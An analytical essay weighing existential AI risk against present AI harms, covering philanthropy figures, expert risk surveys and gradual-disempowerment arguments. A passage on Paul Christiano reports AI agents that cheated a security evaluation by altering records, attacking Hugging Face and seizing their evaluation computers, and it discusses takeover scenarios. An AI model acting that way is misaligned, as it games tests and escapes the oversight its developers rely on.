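The largest known funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical safety, security and building the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The organization expects its commitments to pass $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone. The estimates for individual funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to a little over $500 million for 2025 and about $1.8 billion for 2026, though they are rough and count some money twice.

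Foundations concerned with AI's present effects have much less to spend. In October 2025 ten of them, including Ford and Mozilla, pledged $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The pledge averages $100 million a year and also covers education and the arts. The first grants from their shared fund came in May 2026. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, and several others. Another $10 million went into an open call for community-led projects, which Humanity AI (2026) launched in September. By comparison, Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for one new alignment research organisation.

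The comparison is incomplete because governments, universities and companies also pay for work on present harms, and some safety grants go to problems in current systems. But Bao and Zeng's complaint that existential risk lacks the resources to match its publicity no longer fits what large donors are doing.

Funding could be unequal without one cause having taken money from the other. Showing that it had would require knowing what the donors would otherwise have done. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose other large causes include global health and farm animal welfare. If more money for AI safety has reduced funding for any other cause, that cause is more likely to be malaria prevention than research on biased algorithms. Yet even malaria prevention does not seem to have lost funding. Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments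 to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving and its partner foundation would give global health programmes $4.5 billion from 2026 to 2028.

The next wave of AI safety funding may also come from a source separate from the funding for work on present harms. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, links this wave to AI companies' plans to sell shares to the public. People who grow rich from those sales might never have considered giving to the AI Now Institute, which works on such harms.

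Funding for work on present harms has also grown since extinction became a public topic. Grunewald found that the Ford and MacArthur foundations kept funding AI ethics organisations through 2023, and that ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million that November. The $500 million pledge followed two years later. That pledge might have been larger without competition from concerns about extinction, but these figures provide no evidence of that.

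The clearest recent loss of research on present AI harms resulted from President Trump's campaign against diversity programmes, not from extinction warnings. In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation cancelled about 430 research grants worth $328 million, according to Nextgov's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). Only some of these concerned AI. One cancelled project studied how AI could reduce bias in medical information, and others helped people detect deepfakes, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs*.

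Work on existential risk and work on present harms compete directly when one donor pays for both. The OpenAI Foundation promised to give at least $1 billion in 2026. The Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists medical research, model safety, protection for young users, biological threats and jobs among the foundation's priorities. Whatever total the board sets, a grant for model safety leaves less money for workers who lose their jobs.

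### Researchers

Money can also draw people from one field to another, even when the fields have separate donors. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it funds to offer higher salaries to compete for talent. It also approved $10 million towards an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Those recruits would leave mathematics, but higher salaries might also lead a computer scientist to choose safety research over fairness research.

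The co-authorship study by Roytburg and Miller is sometimes relevant to this question but cannot answer it. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stay within one camp, which shows that the two fields are separate. But separate fields can both grow, and if an ethics researcher moved into safety along with all their colleagues, the figure would barely change. The sample contains 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety, so it is hard to believe that safety had already displaced ethics, at least at the twelve conferences they studied.

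Roytburg and Miller's most striking claim is that about 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the links between AI safety and AI ethics. Their detailed results, however, are about authors: the best-connected 5 percent lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authorship between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent, so most of the concentration arises because a few people write papers with a great many others. Better evidence of a gap between the fields is that only 16.9 percent of safety-ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are shuffled.

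To detect diversion, a study would need to follow individual researchers and students over time and record what those who entered AI safety had previously worked on or planned to work on.

A newer version of the distraction claim concerns how researchers test AI systems. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) introduces the term "trajectory neglect" for cases where assessors concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents and so underestimate harms that develop over a long history of use. An assessor might sample a chatbot's answers, find none unacceptable, and wrongly conclude that months of daily use are safe. This blind spot is plausible, but extinction warnings are only one possible cause of it. Another is that testing single answers is cheaper than following users for months.

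### Legislation

Swoboda and colleagues draw their evidence about politicians mainly from the United States. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. So politicians who heard the warnings of extinction did not stop acting on present harms. However, legislators spent time writing and debating the vetoed bill, and we cannot tell from the laws that passed which others they might have passed instead.

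Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is a better example for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness together. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally focus on global dangers, just as climate summits discuss warming more than air pollution. The organisers said that other international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. Because the summit had limited sessions, existential risk did take places on the agenda that could have gone to present harms, though the summit might not have happened without the fear of catastrophe.

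*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that stories about AI risk shape and constrain what governments do. It compares people who warn of extinction, critics who stress present harms, and accelerationists, who call regulation premature. The accelerationists matter to the claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms, because legislators can also choose to do nothing. If accelerationists persuade legislators, bills on biased hiring and dangerous models may both fail without either having crowded out the other.

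### When the two causes compete

In economics, two goods are substitutes if people buy less of one when they buy more of the other, as with tea and coffee, and complements if buying more of one increases demand for the other, as with printers and ink. Attention to present harms and attention to existential risk can be either substitutes or complements, depending on who is deciding and what they control.

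Warnings of extinction and concern about present harms compete when both draw on something fixed, such as one foundation's annual budget, a committee's remaining hearings or a researcher's working week. They compete less when the total can grow. If a donor gives more to AI safety by giving more overall, other causes lose no money, although work on AI safety and work on present harms may still compete for the same staff.

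Efforts to address present harms and existential risk complement each other when the same measure helps with both, or when action on one makes action on the other easier. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger over chatbots and suicide will lead to independent audits, safety testing before release and legal liability, which could also help prevent catastrophes. They admit that governments might settle for age limits on chatbots, which would do little to reduce existential risk.

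The invented funding choice is a case of pure substitution. The board has a fixed $100 million, restoring benefits does nothing to prevent extinction, and Project B restores nobody's benefits. The board cannot give the same dollar to both projects, whether or not extinction warnings distract voters, journalists or legislators from present harms.

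## Whether present harms can add up to an existential catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that the harms AI ethics researchers study could build up until civilisation permanently collapses. If she is right, some work on present harms is also work on existential risk.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Most writing on existential risk from AI is about what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, in which one sudden event, usually caused by a superintelligent system, brings about the catastrophe. Her main example is a system told to make as many paperclips as possible, which goes wrong in the same way as Bostrom's calculating device. Each computer, factory or power supply the paperclip system seizes makes the next one easier to seize, and nothing in society is strong enough to stop it.

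Accumulative risk comes from many less powerful systems. Kasirzadeh borrows from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, to describe how the damage grows:

1. Separate AI systems cause local damage, such as a trading error or a wave of fake videos.
2. The damage spreads through connections. One bad trade, for example, sets off a chain of automated trades.
3. The effects reinforce each other. A government watches its citizens more closely, they resist, and it responds with more surveillance.
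4. Institutions, markets and trust become so weak that a modest shock causes a collapse that nobody can reverse.

She compares this to climate change, where emissions that each seem minor add up to a significant total. A simple formula shows how present harms could matter even if they never cause a disaster by themselves.

Probability of irreversible collapse = probability of a severe shock × probability that society cannot recover from it

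Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20 percent chance of a severe shock this century and a 1 in 1,000 chance that society could not recover from it. The risk of irreversible collapse is then 1 in 5,000. If misinformation and unemployment double the chance that society could not recover, the risk rises to 1 in 2,500, even though nobody has built a more dangerous AI.

### The "perfect storm"

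Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

In the story, personalised propaganda has made sensible public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hijack household devices and use them to attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to design deadlier germs, and people cannot tell a real message from a forged one. Democracies have adopted the surveillance methods of authoritarian states, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-led one. AI systems also single out some groups for unfair scrutiny.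 Life goes on despite all this, until a final sequence of events:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity.
2. Financial markets, which AI had already destabilised, crash.
3. Riots break out. After years of disinformation, people are too divided and distrustful to restore order.
4. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks, which used to make small errors, begin to fail badly.
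5. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Recovery becomes extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

The attack that triggers the collapse in this story takes out the power grids of three continents, which would be a disaster even for a healthy society. This makes it hard to tell how much of the collapse comes from the earlier harms and how much from the attack. A reader could reasonably conclude that the priority is to protect power grids.

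The last step is the least convincing. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. But the world recovered from the worst of that emergency, partly because the same connections carried vaccines and knowledge. Her reply shows that a collapse could be global, but not that it would be permanent. If people eventually rebuilt, the collapse would be catastrophic but not existential. She allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis, about catastrophic risk, which is much easier to defend.

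She does not estimate how likely any of this is or settle how to identify the thresholds beyond which society could not recover. She sees no inherent reason to consider accumulative risk less plausible than decisive risk, and hopes computer simulations will test the idea. She answers the objection that such a complicated process is impossible to predict by arguing that its complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring. That is a good reason to collect data, but until someone does, a board can calculate very little from the hypothesis.

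Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in such scenarios hardly fight back. Kasirzadeh includes feedback that makes each problem worse but, according to Jedlička, none that corrects it. In the past, disruptive technology has provoked organised resistance, from the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI in 2023. The criticism is slightly too strong, because Kasirzadeh does describe a capacity for self-correction that weakens over time, but she doesn't explain why it would weaken faster than people organised. Jedlička also sees a danger in resistance, because conflict over AI could itself cause some of the worst disruption, even before the most advanced systems arrive.

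### Losing control without a collapse

*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes another slow route to existential catastrophe, which needs no blackout or war. People gradually lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, one of the paper's authors later summarised the argument that economies and states serve people fairly well mainly because they need people, and that this reason disappears once AI does the work better.

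CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* illustrates the economic part with an imaginary company that makes hammers. Robots become available that make hammers much faster than its workers, and AI agents can run the business side. An owner who refuses to use them may go bankrupt, and workers who are no longer needed gain nothing by striking. In culture, AI systems come to produce most of what people read and watch. Societies have so far needed people to stay alive and productive, which limited how harmful their ideas could become, and that limit would no longer apply. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens and can use AI to influence what they think. When people lose influence over the economy, culture or the state, it becomes harder for them to keep their influence over the other two.

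Oil states offer a partial comparison. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments funded by oil have little incentive to look after their people, and that the same would be true of governments funded by AI. It wrongly lists Saudi Arabia among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia is still a useful example, because its government keeps many citizens comfortable while giving them little say. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly notes that people could remain numerous and prosperous while losing influence over civilisation's direction. The loss would be permanent only if they had no realistic way of regaining that influence. Heavy reliance on AI does not by itself mean that people have lost influence or that they cannot realistically regain it.

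The most detailed reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is a set of rough notes that accepts much of the analysis but doubts that everyone would lose power. If wages disappear, income goes to the people who own the machines. If the AI is aligned, meaning that it does what people want, the heads of the leading governments and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them. The notes estimate that all humans losing power to aligned AI is roughly a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, though this is one person's guess after a couple of days of work.

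Legal ownership does not always bring real control. British tax collectors work for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has almost no say in what they collect. But English kings noticed when they were losing power, and one of them fought Parliament and was beheaded. A ruling group that saw it was losing power to machines would probably fight too.

Even if the reply is right about the owners, it gives everyone else little reassurance. Permanent rule by a few hundred people could be an existential catastrophe, as Greaves's example of a totalitarian regime shows. But preventing a small group from taking permanent control requires different laws from preventing AI from displacing everybody.

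The notes also suggest leaving most of the work until later, since gradual problems give people time to understand them and respond. *How to Count AIs* (2026) also presents a hopeful view of political remedies, suggesting that voters could ban AI from critical sectors, or let AI-run companies grow only if they had proved trustworthy. These remedies work only while voters still have power, so waiting has a drawback that is hard to see in advance. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

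So far there is little direct evidence either way. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that they might lead users to hold false beliefs, adopt values that were not their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. The most common severe risk, that of distorting a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users asked Claude for the exact words of romantic messages, and a few regretted sending what it wrote. Users rated riskier conversations higher than average, which is worrying if companies train models to please users.

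Such conversations also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. But that trend comes from conversations on which users chose to send feedback, and the kind of person who does so may have changed. More importantly, the study measured individuals rather than societies. Someone who lets a chatbot write their love letters can still vote and strike, and even people with excellent judgement can lose influence because employers no longer need them.

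Institutions would be a better place to look. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux of the research organisation RAND suggests tracking how often people overrule an AI recommendation, how long they have to decide, and how many tasks a system controls. He is especially concerned about AI choosing which options people see, because people won't notice that an option has been left out if they never knew about it.

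### Counting a harm twice

If a present harm also raises existential risk, reducing it has two benefits.

Value of reducing a present harm = benefit to its victims + (reduction in the probability of catastrophe × loss if the catastrophe happens)

Suppose that Project A restores people's benefits and also some of their trust in the state, and so lowers the chance of extinction by one in a hundred million. That is a hundredth of Project B's effect, so Project A gains a hundredth of Project B's value in addition to its value for the 50,000 people. The board should add this amount if it has grounds to believe the effect is real. But nobody has measured it, and the true figure could be a thousand times smaller. The board should likewise credit Project B if its safety work also catches biased systems.

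Both gains are real, but one may be larger than the other. Restoring benefits may make society slightly more resilient, but someone who cared only about resilience would probably spend the money on something else, such as backup power for hospitals.

The second benefit also requires a separate argument for each harm. The argument about lost work is one of the better developed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how capable AI, once widely used, could leave people unable to earn enough to survive. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues that declining shared prosperity could polarise societies and lead to catastrophe, and compares this with the Industrial Revolution. The comparison supports the claim about polarisation better than the claim about catastrophe, because the Industrial Revolution caused misery and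 unrest but no irreversible collapse.

Discrimination is harder to connect to existential risk. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not all social risks have existential implications, and discriminatory profiling contributes very little to the catastrophe in her own scenario, where the grids would still fail and the wars would still start without it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has no heading for discrimination among its five accumulative risks, which are the erosion of knowledge, concentrated power, mass unemployment, values that become impossible to change, and human enfeeblement. Extreme injustice can also be stable, since many societies have kept slaves for centuries without collapsing.

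Some existential risks also have no smaller version that people could fix first. An AI system might behave perfectly until it was powerful enough to take over, or one group might use AI to design an extremely deadly virus. Fairer welfare decisions would do almost nothing to prevent either.

Treating injustice only as a risk factor is also morally mistaken. The Dutch tax authority wronged the families it falsely accused of fraud, and it would have wronged them just as much, and owed them the same redress, even if nobody else had lost trust in the government. That approach would give more weight to victims who are numerous or angry enough to destabilise a country than to a small group that suffers quietly.

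### Measures that help with both, and measures that do not

Some policies, such as outside audits, address both kinds of harm directly, so they are attractive even without a proven link between the two. An independent examiner with access to a company's systems can check whether a model rejects qualified Black applicants, and whether it helps people make weapons or deceives its operators. These are different tests, and passing one is little evidence of passing the other, but both need examiners whom the company cannot dismiss for finding problems.

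Incident reporting could also help. If agencies had to report wrongful denials of benefits, victims could get their money back sooner, and regulators might notice the same fault in several places. Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Incident reports would give these bodies information to share, but no warning of a disaster that comes without smaller failures first.

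A right to have automated decisions reviewed by an official could also serve both aims. It protects the person who has lost a benefit, and it keeps people in the habit of overruling machines. The review becomes a formality unless the official has enough time and authority to disagree.

The aims of reducing present harms and preventing existential catastrophe conflict over the open release of model weights, the numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Researchers can study its biases without the company's permission, and developers in poorer countries can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. Open release also keeps a few firms from controlling the technology. But users can remove the safeguards, and a company cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied. The benefits probably outweigh the danger for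 a weak model, but probably not for one that could help design a pandemic virus.

Slowing the development of more powerful AI would give safety researchers more time, and workers and governments more time to adapt. But it could delay medical advances, as Jecker and colleagues warn, and it would leave existing systems running. A pause on new models would not help a family that an algorithm had wrongly cut off from benefits.

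Surveillance may be the most awkward case. Kasirzadeh suggests international monitoring of advanced AI development, under centralised control, to prevent a decisive catastrophe. Monitoring a few large data centres need not intrude on ordinary people. But if dangerous AI could run on a home computer, governments might want to watch everyone who owned one, which would add to the surveillance and distrust that weaken society in her scenario.

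## How certain and how severe the different harms are

Many experts do not think the risk of extinction from AI is tiny, and present harms are less certain than they look, though people often describe the dispute as a choice between a very unlikely catastrophe and certain harm. A small reduction in risk does not mean the risk is small. In the invented funding choice, Project A is sure to help 50,000 people and Project B lowers the risk of extinction by only one in a million, but the risk itself was 5 percent.

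### What 272 experts expected by 2030

The broadest recent comparison is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds, they see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can change their own answers. The study had 272 experts from 37 countries and three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. About four in five experts completed all three.

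The experts considered 24 risks, ranging from unfair discrimination to AI that pursues its own goals. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points of probability among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios: "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make sensible and cost-effective efforts.

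On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, on a scale of 1 to 5. The ranges in brackets show how far the average might move with a different sample of experts.

| Risk | What it covers | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations |
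|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI that can deceive, design weapons, attack computers or copy itself | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | A race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | People who use AI to build weapons or attack computers | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | A few groups that gain most of the power and wealth from AI | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
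| False information | AI that unintentionally produces or spreads falsehoods | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 7% |

The last figure for false information comes from PPC Land (2026), a trade news site. Mitigations lowered the expected severity of every risk, but five still had more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Three of them are in the table: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation. The other two were environmental harm (12 percent) and inequality and unemployment (11 percent).

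Loss of control is not in the top five. The closest category, AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, had about a 17 percent chance of catastrophe under business as usual and 9 percent with mitigations. Both figures are higher than those for false information, which made the top five because average severity also includes harm that is serious but not catastrophic. The ranking probably understates concern about loss of control, because "dangerous capabilities" includes harm from systems that escape human control.

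Discrimination and loss of privacy were also outside the top five. With mitigations, every risk still had more than a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, so these two fell between 5 and 10 percent. An expert could rule out catastrophe from discrimination and still be certain that it would cause serious harm. One gave a 70 percent chance that discrimination would cause "substantial" harm by 2030 and a 30 percent chance that it would cause "severe" harm, which left no chance of catastrophe.

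### What "catastrophic" meant

The top level of the scale is far less severe than extinction. A risk could reach it by causing, for example, more than a million deaths, $100 billion in financial loss, the collapse of democracy worldwide, or a total surveillance state. When a risk could cause several types of harm, MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, told experts to use the highest level reached by any one type. A million deaths would be about one person in 8,200 worldwide. A $100 billion loss without any deaths would barely count as catastrophic in the sense used so far, let alone existential.

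These thresholds are also very unequal in severity. Equating a million deaths with a $100 billion loss implies that one death is as bad as losing $100,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

At least one expert reached the top level for false information by adding up ordinary crime. This person put the cost of scams in Australia alone at around $10 billion a year, and doubted that anyone could keep the damage from AI misinformation below $100 billion over five years. On that reading, five more years of fraud could count as a "catastrophe". Other experts may have been imagining civil wars, which the scale also lists. The average of 12.8 percent for false information combines all these readings.

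The website summary of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is surely right if the catastrophe is a million deaths, but much less obvious if it is $100 billion of fraud, and the averages of the experts' answers don't show which of the two they had in mind.

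It would also be a mistake to add up the 18 risks and conclude that at least one catastrophe is nearly certain. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely that was, and the risks are linked. A successful cyberattack, for instance, might count as three or four of them.

The choice of experts probably pushed the figures up. Some nominated themselves, and all rated only the risks they considered themselves expert in. People who specialise in a danger tend to worry about it more than others do. While 163 experts claimed knowledge of AI's lack of transparency, only 34 claimed knowledge of environmental harm. Few, if any, had a record of accurate forecasting. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which countermeasures would work, so the ranking shows how dangerous the experts think each risk is, not where money would do the most good.

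The answers about responsibility depend less on the scale. For nearly all 24 risks, the experts judged users and other members of the public to be the most vulnerable. They assigned the main responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. This was true of both familiar and speculative risks, so the people who would be harmed by either kind mostly have to rely on others to prevent it.

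### Estimates of existential risk

Estimates of extinction itself are lower. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate short-term predictions, and experts on subjects such as AI and pandemics. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century was roughly 3 percent, and the superforecasters' was much lower. The organisers rewarded participants for persuading one another, but months of debate barely narrowed the gap.

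That 3 percent is now mainly of historical interest, because the tournament ended before the release of ChatGPT. Both groups also underestimated how fast AI would improve. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, experts had given an average probability of 24.6 percent to advances that later happened, and superforecasters had given 9.7 percent. This counts somewhat against the superforecasters' lower estimates of extinction, though someone can misjudge the speed of AI progress and still be right about how dangerous AI is.

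*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's newer survey, conducted in May and June 2026. The survey covered a possible catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10 percent of the people alive, around 820 million, die within five years. The report gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

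| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the rapid-progress scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow-progress scenario, AI's share was roughly 30 percent.

These are not quite estimates of existential risk either, because humanity could recover from the loss of 820 million people, and because the table would leave out a permanent dictatorship that killed nobody. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave about a 25 percent chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040, though countries can recover from authoritarian rule.

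The figures for 2030 are far below those from the Delphi study, probably mostly because the definitions differ, but the two groups also seem to disagree. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would come by 2031. Together, these answers imply a chance of about 16 percent by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher chance, 21.5 percent, to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone by 2030, even though their threshold was a million deaths instead of 50. The Delphi scale did include some harms that the other survey left out, such as the collapse of democracy, but it is still hard to believe that both groups are right.

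### Christiano's warning

Some well-informed people think the risk is higher and closer. Paul Christiano helped to invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a lecture in Toronto on 9 November 2026, published in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he warned, speaking only for himself, of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person facing the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. A permanent loss of control would be existential even if humanity survived.

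Christiano called the risk "high" but did not put a number on it. He said any figure would be subjective, because there was no quantitative model and no set of similar past events to count. He also said that if people built AI in the fastest and easiest way, the chance of a takeover would be about even, and that he hoped the real chance was much lower. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he had estimated a 4 percent chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15 percent within three.

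These statements are consistent, because the coin flip assumes a reckless race and a 15 percent chance of something so bad can reasonably be called high. Another of Christiano's figures is easy to confuse with them. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports his view that, unless development slows, there is a one-in-three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. That is the chance that such AI will exist, whether or not it tries to overthrow the government.

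Christiano relies heavily on recent events. On a test of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours, AI systems had completed under 2 percent acceptably a year earlier and around 40 percent by November. In a separate test of computer security, AI agents cheated to get a good score. They altered records, attacked the software platform Hugging Face, and gained control of the computers running their evaluation. This shows that systems can break out of the limits of a task to score well, which is one step in his argument. It was not a small takeover attempt, because the agents did not treat people as obstacles or try to take over completely.

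Outsiders cannot check all of his evidence. Infobae reports that he told the audience that three researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had spent weeks examining Anthropic's private data and had reached a similar conclusion to his about the pace of AI research. They could not publish the results.

Christiano's 15 percent is much higher than the 1 percent that the median expert in the 2026 survey gave for 2030, even assuming rapid progress. The two figures do not strictly conflict, because a takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity, but they probably also reflect a real disagreement. The survey closed in June, and Christiano said that developments over the last three to six months had been extremely alarming, so some of the forecasters might give higher figures now.

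### What a subjective probability can tell us

A subjective probability measures how strongly someone believes something, not how often it has happened. People can still test such probabilities. If a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance to each of a hundred events, about ten should happen. Nobody can run this test on predictions of human extinction, because extinction would happen only once and leave no one to check the forecasts. The best available test is a forecaster's accuracy on related questions with nearer dates, and both groups in the 2022 tournament did poorly on questions about AI progress.

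The wording of a question can also greatly change the answers. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public about existential risk, the median answer was 5 percent with one wording and 1 in 15 million with another. Experts' answers presumably depend less on wording, but people find it hard to tell very small probabilities apart. Averaging does not solve this problem, because it cancels out individual errors but keeps any mistake that most of the group shares.

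Numerical estimates are still useful because two people can both call a disaster "unlikely" when one means 1 in 10 and the other means 1 in 10,000, and they may not notice that they disagree until they give figures. Comparisons between estimates are often more reliable than the estimates themselves. For example, the median expert thinks rapid AI progress makes a catastrophe this century about five times as likely as slow progress does. That ratio could be roughly right even if both underlying estimates are badly wrong.

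Bareis and colleagues are more sceptical. They argue that nobody can prove or disprove predictions of uncontrollable AI, only judge how plausible they are. They think much of the academic literature makes these futures look more plausible than they are by ignoring complications. Many of the papers they reviewed link the loss of control to machines becoming conscious, self-aware or sentient, without showing that this is possible. Few discuss the infrastructure, companies and politics that such a system would depend on. Bareis and colleagues want researchers to focus less on the worst possible outcome and more on the conditions it would require.

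This is a fair criticism of any paper that predicts sudden change once a machine becomes conscious. It has much less force against Christiano, whose argument does not need conscious machines. He argues that companies train AI systems to get high scores and that the systems increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Researchers can test that claim today, though not the prediction of a takeover. Bareis and colleagues also limited their September 2024 search to peer-reviewed work in two databases, so they left out most company reports and everything that has happened since.

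Showing that someone has argued badly for a high probability does not show that the probability is low.

These surveys estimate how large the risk is, but not how much $100 million would reduce it. The median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 2 percent or 10 percent, depending on how fast AI improves. That gap is 80,000 times as large as the change Project B is supposed to make, so the board would have to estimate the project's effect from what the project does rather than from these surveys. Whether the board should act on such a small probability is a separate question.

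### How certain present harms are

People can be uncertain about whether a present harm is happening, whether AI is causing it, and whether a proposed remedy would work. Those who call present harms certain usually have good evidence that the harm is happening, but they often have much less evidence about the cause or the remedy.

Victims of cybercrime have clearly lost a great deal of money, but it is much harder to say how much of that loss AI caused, since criminals were stealing money online long before chatbots could write convincing emails. The Forecasting Research Institute cites FBI figures that show nearly $21 billion of reported losses in 2025, more than double the $10.3 billion of 2022. The median expert expects reported losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. The $24 billion difference is an estimate of what faster progress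 would add, and it is as subjective as the estimates of catastrophe.

In other cases the cause is clear, but the amount of harm is not. PPC Land describes a 2026 study which found that land around a data centre warms by about 2 degrees Celsius on average after the centre starts operating. Not all data centres run AI, but the link between the building and the heat is fairly direct. The harm depends on who lives nearby and how hot the area already was.

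Sometimes both the harm and its cause are reasonably clear. In May 2026 a court in Munich held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above its search results. The software itself had produced the false claims, so nobody had to separate its effect from other causes. But one ruling does not show how common such errors are, or whether the threat of damages will make them rarer.

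Whether AI caused a harm depends on what would have happened without it. One of the experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues gave the example of a statistical formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it in certain groups of patients, who are then less likely to receive a transplant and more likely to die waiting for one. Compared with a perfectly accurate test, the formula leads to more deaths. But the realistic alternative might be an expensive blood test that these patients' insurance would not cover. If they would otherwise have had no test, the formula may have done less harm than it seems, or even some good, though they would still have a complaint about unequal treatment.

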